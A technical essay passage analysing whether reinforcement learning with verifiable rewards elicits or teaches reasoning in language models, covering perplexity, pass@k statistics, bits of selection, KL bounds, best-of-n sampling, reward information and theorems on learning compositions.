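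The average can hide improbable steps even without repetition. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 have a probability of 99% and ten have a probability of 1%. Its perplexity is about 1.06. If those ten tokens are decisions that any correct solution must get right, the base model gets all ten right only about once in 10^20 attempts. Perplexity does not distinguish uncertainty about such decisions from uncertainty about wording. An ordinary answer with an entropy of 0.35 nats per token has a higher perplexity, about 1.42, even though most of its uncertainty may concern wording that doesn't affect the result.

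Another participant in the discussion reported a test in which perplexity was misleading. Under the base version of GPT-4, a short program written by o4-mini, a much stronger reasoning model, had a perplexity of about 2.5, while the base model's own response to the same prompt had a perplexity of about 6.5. The perplexity argument would imply that the base model was likely to write o4-mini's program. The test used only one prompt, but the problem is general. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain technical conditions, if a Transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the model predicts incorrectly.

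Perplexity is somewhat informative for comparing similar texts. Wu and colleagues computed the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to olympiad problems under a small base model. It averaged 1.17 on problems that only the base model had solved, 1.41 on those that only its RLVR-trained version had solved, and 1.62 on those that neither had solved. But on one AIME set, the figure for problems that only the base model had solved was 1.39, so no single cut-off separates the problems that the base model can solve from the rest.

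The individual tokens on which the two models disagree are more informative. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, token by token, with two versions of it trained with different RLVR methods. One version came from SimpleRL, the project that also produced the trained model in the perplexity analysis. It differed noticeably from the base model at fewer than 2% of token positions. Where the difference was large, its preferred token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time and almost never had a base probability below 1%. The other version was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that permits larger changes. Where it differed greatly from the base model, about 5% of its preferred tokens had a base probability below 1%.

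The objection to the perplexity argument is therefore correct, but for SimpleRL models the token-level evidence supports much of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. The decisive tokens were few, and the base model already gave most of them a substantial probability. The evidence is weaker for DAPO, and Meng and colleagues note that its rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still contribute to its better results.

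A sequence of likely tokens can still be unlikely. On the 2024 AIME problems, Meng and colleagues generated answers with the base model but substituted tokens sampled from the SimpleRL model where the two models' predictions differed strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%. If the base model gave each of those tokens a 30% chance, it would generate all 38 only once in 10^20 attempts. It still solves 8% of the problems unaided because other token sequences also lead to correct answers. The model's success rate therefore can't be calculated by averaging or multiplying the token probabilities of one solution.

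### Zero successes in k samples

Repeated sampling measures p directly, but it gives limited information about a behavior that never appears. Setting the chance that all k samples fail, (1 − p)^k, equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest success probability that the result does not rule out at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three because −ln 0.05 is 2.996, or about 3. If all 128 samples fail, p could still be as high as 2.3%, the cut-off Wang and colleagues used. With 8,192 samples, the limit is 0.037%. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million samples with no successes.

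The bound applies to one problem under one prompt and one set of sampling settings. It also fails in up to 5% of cases, which matters when it is applied to every problem in a benchmark. If a model had a 2.3% chance per sample of solving each of 100 problems, and each problem were sampled 128 times, about five problems would have no correct samples.

In Qu's experiments, GRPO improved only one of three models, a small Gemma model. Before GRPO, this model produced no correct answer to any of 150 test compositions in 64 attempts each. With 95% confidence, this puts its average success rate on those problems below about 0.03%. But Qu later checked the training problems and found that, before GRPO, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. GRPO raised its average success rate on the test problems to 48%.

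### Estimating rare events without waiting for one

Researchers who study rare harmful outputs face the same difficulty. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a behavior's probability is far below 1/n, n samples almost always contain no examples, so sampling cannot distinguish 10^−10 from 10^−20. It studies ways to estimate these probabilities without having to observe the behavior. Unlike in repeated attempts at one problem, the prompt in its setting is random and the model always outputs its most likely token.

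One way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to break it into a series of more common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this for probabilities between about 10^−5 and 10^−9. The method scores inputs by how close they come to producing the behavior, estimates the chance that an input passes each score level given that it has passed the one below, and multiplies these chances.

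The same idea could work for a composition if someone can check intermediate results. Suppose a model has even odds of getting each step of a 20-step chain right, and the chain is divided into four stages of five steps. The model completes a stage about once in 32 attempts, so 1,000 samples of each stage would contain about 31 successes. If each new stage starts from a correct result of the previous one, multiplying the four success rates gives an estimate near the true value of one in a million. This takes 4,000 short samples instead of several million long ones. The estimate will be too low if the model can also reach the answer by a route that the stages leave out.

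Other researchers extrapolate from probabilities that are easier to measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used the probabilities of keywords that indicate a harmful output to forecast how often a larger set of prompts would include some that make such an output fairly likely. The forecasts worked even when no prompt in the evaluation set made a harmful output that likely.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

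If RLVR mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a similar effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling whole texts in proportion to their base probability raised to a power α, with α = 4. A text that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely under this sharpened distribution.

Lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately, so it can favor a different answer than raising the probabilities of complete texts to a power. Suppose a model begins an answer with token a 40% of the time, and only one continuation is then possible. It begins with b 60% of the time, followed by either of two equally likely continuations, so each of those complete texts has a probability of 30%. At a temperature of 1/4, the model chooses b 84% of the time, because b is the more likely first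 token. Raising the probabilities of the complete texts to the fourth power favors a instead, with a 61% chance, because a leads to the most likely complete text.

Sampling exactly from the sharpened distribution would require raising the probability of every possible text to a power and adding up the results, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random position in the text, rewrites everything from there on, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the two versions' probabilities. It does this ten times per block, so the model generates about nine times as many tokens as in ordinary sampling. The program never checks whether an answer is correct.

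For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with the new method and 78.5% after GRPO. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems unlike those in the GRPO training data, the new method scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. The model could clearly do better than its ordinary samples suggested, but lowering the temperature accounted for about three-quarters of the new method's gain on MATH500.

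Zhang and colleagues found that the method helped less on harder problems. On MATH500, it gained 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, while RLVR gained about 13. It did not extend the range of problems that Qwen3-4B-Base solved. With eight attempts at each problem, the sharpened sampler solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, and the ordinary sampler solved 408. On AIME, the method did not consistently improve on always choosing the most likely token.

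The sampler may be part of the problem, since more of its AIME answers ended in repetition or contained no final answer. Others have proposed better samplers. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, proposes a sampler that restarts the text where the model is most uncertain about the next token.

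How much sharpening helps a deep composition depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. A composition of 20 steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about once in a million attempts. If each step has ten possible wrong results with a probability of 5% each, raising the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing them increases the chance of the right result at each step to 99.9%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps to 98%, without any training. If each step has only one wrong result, also with a probability of 50%, every sequence is equally likely and sharpening changes nothing. If that wrong result is even slightly more likely than the right one, sharpening makes success rarer.

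### Three models that succeed once in a million attempts

Suppose a task starts with a string of 20 bits and applies 20 operations to it, each of which turns the current string into a new one. The answer is the final string. Three imaginary models each get it right once in 2^20 attempts, or 1,048,576:

- The chaining model carries out the operations in order. It has an even chance of getting each one right, and a mistake always leads to a wrong answer.
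- The guessing model ignores the question and writes 20 random bits.
- The dormant model carries out all 20 operations almost perfectly if it starts by writing down the intermediate strings. Under the default prompt, it does so only about once in a million attempts and otherwise replies with something irrelevant.

All three models have the same pass@k for every k, so success rates on this task cannot distinguish them. Reading a successful answer might, but finding one would take about a million samples. Three easier tests give different results for each model.

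| Test | Chaining model | Guessing model | Dormant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, default prompt | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| One isolated operation | 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | near 100% if the question triggers the skill |
| First 10 operations supplied | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 | near 100% if the supplied steps trigger the skill |
| First 19 operations supplied | 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | near 100% if the supplied steps trigger the skill |
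| Prompt that triggers the skill | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 | near 100% |

A researcher can test an operation in isolation by supplying the current string and naming the operation to perform. This quickly separates the chaining model from the guessing model, but it can miss a skill that appears only in context. Qu trained some models on one operation alone and on another only as part of compositions. Before reinforcement learning, the models that had seen 300 such compositions almost always failed when asked to perform the second operation alone. Yet every test composition included that operation, and the same models solved between 2% and 9% of the test compositions when given 64 attempts at each.

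Supplying part of a solution shows where the difficulty lies. Qu proposes a "handoff curve", which plots the chance of finishing correctly against the number of steps supplied. For the chaining model, the chance doubles with each step supplied. For the guessing model, the curve stays flat until the supplied steps include the answer. For the dormant model, the chance may jump to almost 100% after a single step, because that step shows what kind of text to continue.

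A changed prompt helps only the dormant model, but someone has to find the right prompt, and a failed search does not prove that none exists. A successful search can also mislead, because if a researcher tries a million prompts on one problem, one of them may work by chance or because it reveals part of the answer. The evidence is much stronger if one fixed prompt works on many new problems.

Real models can combine these cases. A model that starts on the right method once in 1,024 attempts, and must then get ten steps right at even odds each, also succeeds once in 2^20 attempts. The best possible prompt would raise its success rate to one in 1,024, and any further gain would have to come from getting the steps right more often. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest such a mixture. The opening word alone raised their base model's score by 3.2 percentage points, and adopting the trained model's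 later choices, at about 4% of all tokens, added another 5.2.

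## How much selection makes a rare behavior typical

A behavior with probability p needs log₂(1/p) bits of selection to become typical. An even chance needs 1 bit, one in 1,024 needs 10 bits, and one in a million needs about 20 bits. Each bit discards half of the model's remaining outputs, measured by probability, while keeping every output that shows the behavior. After about 20 halvings, only outputs with the one-in-a-million behavior remain.

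Bits of selection also measure the length of a message. Suppose two people run the same model on the same prompt with the same random seeds, so they get identical lists of samples. One of them finds the first correct sample and tells the other its position in the list. That position is 1/p on average, and writing it down takes about log₂(1/p) binary digits.

### The distance to a policy that always succeeds

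Let S be the set of outputs that the checker accepts, and let p be their total probability under the base policy π. Conditioning π on success means discarding every failure and rescaling the rest:

π_S(y) = π(y)/p if y is in S, and 0 otherwise

The KL divergence of a policy μ from π is the average of log(μ(y)/π(y)) over outputs y drawn from μ. For π_S, this ratio is 1/p for every output it can produce, so the divergence is exactly log(1/p). This is the number of bits of selection when the logarithm is base 2. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and 20 bits are about 13.9 nats.

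No other policy that always succeeds is closer to π. If μ produces only outputs in S, then π(y) = p × π_S(y) for each of them, so

KL(μ‖π) = KL(μ‖π_S) + log(1/p)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical. Every policy that always succeeds is therefore at least log(1/p) away, and only π_S is exactly that far. A trained model usually ends up further away because training also changes wording, length and format, so its measured KL divergence does not show how rare success was before training.

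Reaching a success rate s below 100% takes less. The smallest possible divergence is

s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

A behavior that starts with a probability of one in 2^20 needs at least 9 bits of selection to reach a success rate of 50%, 17.5 bits to reach 90% and 20 bits to reach 100%.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the optimal policy approaches π_S as the penalty's weight, β, shrinks. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the known solution, in which the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β), so raising a one-in-a-million behavior to even odds requires a β of about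 0.07. Some experiments in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used 0.001. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales its rewards, but a penalty that small would hardly stop a model from adopting a rare solution, so the difficulty is finding one.

### Whole attempts and single steps

If a chain has n independent steps and the model gets each right with probability q, it gets the whole chain right with probability p = qⁿ, and making a correct chain typical takes n × log₂(1/q) bits of selection. The number of bits grows linearly with the length of the chain, while the average number of attempts per success, (1/q)ⁿ, grows exponentially.

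A 20-step chain with a 50% chance of success at each step needs 20 bits of selection. A researcher who can check only the final answer needs 1,048,576 whole attempts on average, or about 21 million steps. A researcher who can check each step and redo it if it is wrong needs an average of two tries per step, or 40 steps. Checking every five steps takes about 32 tries for each of four stages, or 640 steps. Checking every ten steps takes about 20,480. The total selection is 20 bits in every case, but the number of steps required depends on how many of those bits each check must supply.

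Checking steps requires a way to recognize correct intermediate results, and a program that only compares final answers cannot do this. A correct step can also fail to advance the solution, as when a valid inference in a proof brings the conclusion no closer, so selecting by steps may keep a partial solution that the model cannot finish.

Training on outcome rewards does not check or save intermediate steps. Training on easier problems can have a similar effect if what the model learns from them transfers to longer chains, because checking the final answer to a two-step problem is in effect a check after two steps. Several theorems give conditions under which this works.

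A graded reward, which gives partial credit, also divides up the selection. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) trained a model to sort words into categories, with two kinds of reward. When only an exact match counted, the average reward stayed near zero for 100,000 attempts, because exact matches were too rare to learn from. When the reward instead measured how close the answer was in meaning to a reference model's answer, the average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two rewards use different scales, so these figures do not show how many exact matches the second model produced.

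### Best-of-n sampling

Selection does not require training. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this method only returns answers within the base model's support, since the base model generated all of them.

Researchers long took the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base policy to be exactly log n − (n − 1)/n nats. The formula follows if rewards vary continuously and no two answers tie. Each answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's answers that score lower. The ranks of ordinary samples are uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best of n samples has density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n−1)) over the selected answers. The average of log u among them is −1/n, so the divergence is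 log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound in general. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which is 1 bit from the base policy, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. Their proof of the bound assumes that no two outputs have the same reward, and a pass/fail checker violates that assumption. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound under a weaker assumption that allows ties.

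With a pass/fail reward and ties broken at random, best-of-n succeeds with probability s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals pass@n. It does not change the relative probabilities among the successful answers or among the failed ones, so its divergence is the smallest possible for that success rate.

If a behavior has a probability of one in 2^20 and n is also 2^20, best-of-n succeeds 63% of the time. Its exact divergence is about 11.7 bits, while the bound is 18.6. With five times as many samples, it succeeds 99.3% of the time, at a divergence of 19.8 bits and a bound of 20.9. Beyond that, the exact divergence levels off at 20 bits while the bound keeps rising. As a result, log n can greatly overstate how far selection has moved a policy.

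Best-of-n has to draw n new samples for every prompt. Training can do the search once and store the result in the model's parameters, provided that the search finds enough successes to learn from.

### How much information a reward carries

A rollout is one sampled attempt during training. A pass/fail reward has only two possible values, so each rollout gives at most one bit of information. The average amount is the entropy of the result:

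H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

The average information from a rollout reaches one bit only when the model succeeds half the time. On a one-in-a-million task, a success provides about 20 bits, but almost every rollout fails, and a nearly certain failure provides almost no information. The average is therefore about 0.00002 bits. The table gives the figures for chains in which each step has a 50% chance of success.

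| Steps in the chain | Bits of selection | Average whole attempts per success | Average information per rollout, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00002 |
| 40 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 4 × 10^−11 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the average information received up to and including the first success. For the 20-step chain, this is about 21.4 bits, close to the 20 bits of selection the chain needs, but receiving them takes about a million rollouts. With a check after every step, 40 short attempts provide one bit each.

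A rollout may be thousands of tokens long, but its text adds nothing to this total, because the model generated it from its own distribution. Morris and colleagues make this point when they compare reinforcement learning with training on demonstrations. Without the rewards, the sampled answers contain no information about how to do the task better, so k rollouts provide at most k bits.

### Is reinforcement learning inefficient?

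*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this small amount of information with what a model gets from pretraining. Identifying one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are partly predictable from their context. Ord estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token during most of pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single reward, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that long agent tasks take a million tokens per attempt, which would give less than one bit per million tokens.

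These figures assume the best case, in which the model succeeds half the time. If it instead succeeds in one of every million attempts on average, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, it writes about ten billion tokens per success.

A model can also spend most of its training at low success rates, where rewards carry the least information. Raising a success rate from one in a million to one in 100 covers four of the six factors of ten between one in a million and certainty. During that stretch, each rollout's reward carries at most about 0.08 bits on average. If each factor of ten takes a similar amount of computation, as scaling laws for pretraining suggest, the stretch takes up most of the training. Developers can avoid much of it by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, or by first training it on text that resembles the desired behavior.

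Ord stresses that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Rewards with more than two levels could carry more information. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters for the task and the exact wording of a hasty web forum comment hardly matters. Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and he expects the shortage of information to limit its breadth.

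The main reply to the inefficiency argument is that the bits from reinforcement learning are more valuable. In practice, reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within hundreds or a few thousand updates. Next-token prediction supplies far more bits, but most of them concern wording and other details that don't affect whether a solution is correct. An outcome reward depends only on success, so a few bits may be enough if the model needs only a small change. Morris and colleagues add that sampling many answers helps to identify the features that make an answer more likely to be correct, because those features repeatedly occur with higher rewards, while the effects of irrelevant ones tend to cancel out.

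This reply explains why reinforcement learning works well on models that are already fairly capable, but not how a model could learn from successes it never samples. It also includes the concession that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch. The two arguments are compatible because one is about how quickly a model receives information and the other is about how much it needs.

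A model can also need much less information from rewards than the number of bits of selection. In the earlier example, sharpening raised the probability of a 20-step composition from about one in a million to 98%. This moved the policy by more than 19 bits, and it required no reward because the base model already favored the right result at each step. Bits of selection measure how far the policy must move, and they equal the information required only if the learner can do no better than search through the model's outputs.

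### One change of weights for many prompts

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each of 1,000 prompts. Selecting an answer to each prompt separately takes 20 bits per prompt, or 20,000 bits in total. Changing the model's weights may take far fewer, because one change affects the answers to all the prompts.

The size of the weight change needed depends on what the prompts have in common. If each of 1,000 prompts asks for its own random 20-bit password, there are 2^20,000 possible lists of passwords. Weight changes that can be written in b bits can produce at most 2^b different models, so for almost every list b must be about 20,000. If the prompts instead all call for the same method, such as writing down the intermediate strings before answering, a single small change may work for all 1,000 and also for prompts outside the training set.

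Improving the primitive steps also helps every chain that uses them. If training raises accuracy from 50% to 99% per step, a 20-step chain that needed 20 bits of selection now needs only 0.29 bits. Most of the information for this improvement can come from short chains, where successes are common.

Morris and colleagues tested how small a useful weight change can be. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes the model and adds a fixed set of random patterns to its weights. GRPO trains only the strengths of these patterns, and many layers can share the same strengths. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they trained 13 strengths, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. After training on difficult mathematics problems, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 strengths produced about two-thirds of the gain from full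 training.

The paper's most striking figure is less certain. It reports that training 13 parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 76% to 91%. But another of its tables lists the untrained model at 88.2%, which would make the gain only about three points.

Imitation did worse than reinforcement learning when so few parameters were trained. Training on demonstrations brought the model to 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% after GRPO. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation has to store irrelevant details of the demonstrations, which supports the view that rewards carry few but useful bits. However, the demonstrations were not the model's own answers, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data.

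Similarly, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

These results show that a tiny change can affect many answers, but not that it can make a very rare composition reliable. The Qwen model already solved most GSM8K problems before training. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to perform as well, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

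### Measuring elicitation in bits

Researchers have tried to use amounts of information to distinguish elicitation, which brings out an ability a model already has, from teaching, which adds a new one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. This length includes any prompt, training examples or weight changes in the program, but not standard software libraries.

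No general method can find the shortest program, so every measured length is an upper bound. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A model can therefore score low under a default prompt and still have an ability that takes little information to bring out.

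Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. A randomly initialized model never got above 1.1%. On this account, pretraining makes a high score possible, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. Post-training included GSM8K's training data, which may explain part of the reduction in program length. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

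The definition limits a program's length but not its running time, which is a serious weakness when studying rare compositions. A program that samples from the model until a checker accepts the answer takes only a few lines. If the checker is also short, the task has low complexity even when each success takes a trillion samples. Some compositions, such as the nested string functions, can be computed by a short ordinary program without the model. The existence of a short program therefore doesn't mean that anyone could obtain the behavior from the model with a practical amount of computation.

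*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) measures the information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so an answer to which the model assigns probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits. Both then train their copies on that answer in the same way, and she uses the updated model to encode the next one. By the end of the list, Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent him its parameters.

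The excess description length (EDL) is the total length of these messages minus the length needed to encode the same number of new answers with the final model. Suppose four answers take 6, 4, 2 and 1 bits to encode, and each new answer takes 1 bit with the final model. The total is 13 bits, and four new answers would take 4 bits, so the EDL is 9 bits. If the answers are random, the model may memorize them, but it does not get better at predicting new ones, and the expected EDL is zero.

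*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives measures of this kind firmer support by proving that prequential regret, a similar excess of message length, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. That length depends on which parameters the training algorithm tends to produce.

Donoway and colleagues report that in elicitation, the EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows, because the first few examples provide most of the useful information. In teaching, it rises at first. In their experiments, LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights, began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, but only above 1 bit in teaching. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance made later training on a related task look like elicitation and cut the information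 that training required by a factor of 10 to 100.

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that also uses EDL, reports that a few bits in a single example can sometimes unlock much of a model's maximum performance. Donoway and colleagues explain such cases by arguing that one yes-or-no label can provide many bits about which rule to follow. An unlikely label can do this, but yes-or-no labels provide at most one bit on average. If 1,024 rules are equally likely, a label that rules out all but one provides 10 bits, but such a label occurs only once in 1,024 times. Similarly, a success on a one-in-a-million task provides about 20 bits, but the average rollout provides almost none. A single example can still have a large effect if the model has only a few likely rules to choose between, or if the answer is longer than one yes-or-no label.

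EDL covers only supervised fine-tuning, where the training data contain the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, Alice has no fixed list of answers to send, because the model generates its own attempts and the rewards depend on which attempts it samples.

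## Theorems on when outcome rewards can teach a composition

An outcome reward can teach a composition only if some of the model's own attempts reach the correct answer. The right steps must also be more common in those successful attempts than in all attempts overall. Theorists have studied both conditions, mostly in models far simpler than real language models.

### A model that chooses among fixed skills

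*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyzes a model that already has every skill it needs and only has to learn which one to use at each step. The model writes an answer of S tokens. At each step it picks one of several skills, and that skill determines the next token from the text so far. Training changes how likely the model is to pick each skill at each step, but not what the skills do. One target sequence of skills always produces an answer that the checker accepts, and other sequences may sometimes do so too.

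Two simplifications matter later. The chance of picking a skill depends only on the step number, not on the prompt or the text so far. Each step also has its own parameters, so what the model learns about step 3 does not change which skill it picks at step 4.

Training uses only accepted answers and makes the skills that appear in them more likely. Let A be the event that the model picks a certain skill at a certain step. The task-advantage ratio compares the chance of success with and without that choice:

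ρ = P(accepted | A) / P(accepted | not A)

On average, one update changes the score of that skill's token by an amount proportional to

P(A | accepted) × (1 − P(A)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

The first two factors are never negative, so the sign depends on ρ alone. Training reinforces the choice if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. By Bayes' rule, the expression equals P(A | accepted) − P(A), which is how much more common the choice is among accepted answers than among all answers. Suppose a model picks a skill half the time and succeeds in 3% of attempts with it and 1% of attempts without it. Then ρ is 3, the skill appears in 75% of accepted answers, and the expression equals 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

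The result would be the same if the success rates were three in a million and one in a million. The size of an update does not depend on how rare success is, because failures never enter the batch.

### Iterations that grow with the square of the length

The main positive theorem assumes that the right skill at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α above 0, and that every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. This must hold for the base model and for every policy that is at least as likely as the base model to pick the right skill at each step. Let p₀ be the base model's lowest probability of picking the right skill at any step, and let m be the smaller of p₀ and the error rate ε that the developer will accept. With high probability, the model then reaches a success rate of at least 1 − ε after

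T = C × (1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m) / m²

iterations, where C is a constant. Apart from the logarithm, doubling the length of the chain quadruples the number of iterations.

Barzilai and colleagues show that the assumption can hold for chains of any length, using a task where a chain with a wrong step can still be accepted. Each wrong step multiplies the chance of acceptance by λ, the chance of recovering from that step. The ratio for the right skill is therefore 1/λ at any chain length. With a 50% chance of recovery, the ratio is 2 and α is 1.

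Each iteration in the theorem, however, needs a full batch of accepted answers. The formula counts only iterations, not the failed attempts made while sampling that batch. If a model picks the right skill half the time and recovers from half of its wrong steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.75. A 20-step chain then passes about once in 315 attempts (0.75^20), a 40-step chain once in 99,000, and a 100-step chain once in three trillion. The number of iterations grows with the square of the length, but the number of attempts needed for the first iteration still grows exponentially.

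The following table applies the theorem to 20-step chains on which the model picks the right skill half the time.

| Chance of recovering from a wrong step | Ratio ρ for the right skill | Factor 1 + 1/α in the number of iterations | Attempts per accepted answer at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 315 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.1 | 156,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.01 | 860,000 |

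The bound on iterations is thus lowest where successes are hardest to find. If almost any mistake gets an answer rejected, an accepted answer is strong evidence that every step was right, but the model almost never produces one. The required batch size also grows roughly with the square of the length, so the number of accepted answers the theorem requires grows with about the fourth power.

Training uses most of its samples early. Once the model picks the right skill 90% of the time, the 20-step chain with 50% recovery passes about once in three attempts. Barzilai and colleagues write that training can scale to moderately long chains without an exponential penalty in samples. That is reasonable for chains of about 20 steps with frequent recovery, but for much longer chains the theorem shows only that training would work if successful attempts came from some other source.

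### When successes are common but uninformative

A task can also be hard when successes are common. In the parity problem, the input is a string of d values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the values at certain hidden positions. The model reads the string from left to right and at each position either multiplies its running product by the value or ignores it. A model that makes these choices at random is right half the time, so it has plenty of successes to learn from.

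These successes show almost nothing about the hidden positions. If even one of the d choices is wrong, the result is unrelated to the true answer and matches it half the time. A right choice at one position therefore helps only if the other d − 1 choices are also right, which has a probability of 1/2^(d−1). The ratio for the right choice is

ρ = 1 + 1/2^(d−1)

so α is 1/2^(d−1), or about two in a million for 20 values. A right choice then raises the success rate from 50% to 50.0001%, and detecting such a difference by counting successes takes about a trillion attempts.

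When α is this small, the theorem's bound on training time is exponential in d. This is only an upper bound, so to show that training must take that long, Barzilai and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that parities are hard for neural networks to learn. The examples do contain enough information, since a program that solves linear equations can find the hidden positions from little more than d examples. Training becomes efficient if it supervises the intermediate results.

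The researchers doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are this bad, since a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a correct answer. But the same calculation applies to any chain in which a mistake turns the final answer into a random guess. If there are M possible answers and the model gets each of n steps right with probability q, a correct final answer is 1 + (M − 1) × q^(n−1) times as likely after a right step as after a wrong one. For 20 steps with q = 1/2 and answers from 0 to 999, as on AIME, this ratio is about 1.002, and nearly all accepted answers are lucky guesses. With a million possible answers the ratio is about 3, because lucky guesses are then about as rare as fully correct chains. A question with many possible answers therefore gives a much clearer signal about a deep composition than a yes-or-no question.

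### How training can settle on the wrong steps

Training can eliminate the right solution even when it is common. In another example from the same paper, the prompt is a single token, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The model adds two tokens, choosing for each between a skill that writes 1 and a skill that writes 2. The checker accepts only 1-1-1, 2-1-1 and 1-2-2. Writing 1 twice therefore always passes, writing 2 twice passes only when the prompt is 1, and writing one of each never passes.

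Let p be the model's chance of writing 1 at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds only by writing 1 again, which has probability p. If it writes 2 first, it has to write 2 again and the prompt has to be 1, which together have probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for the right skill is therefore

ρ = 2p / (1 − p)

This is above 1 exactly when p is above 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that with very large batches, a model that starts with p above 1/3 reaches 100% success, while one that starts below 1/3 ends up always writing 2, which succeeds 50% of the time.

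A base model with p = 0.3 writes the perfect solution in 9% of its attempts, so 16 samples would contain it 78% of the time. Training raises the model's average success rate from 33.5% to 50%, but the model can no longer answer prompt 2, and its average pass@k at large k falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Training suppresses the perfect solution, even though sampling would often find it, because another habit earns more reward at the time.

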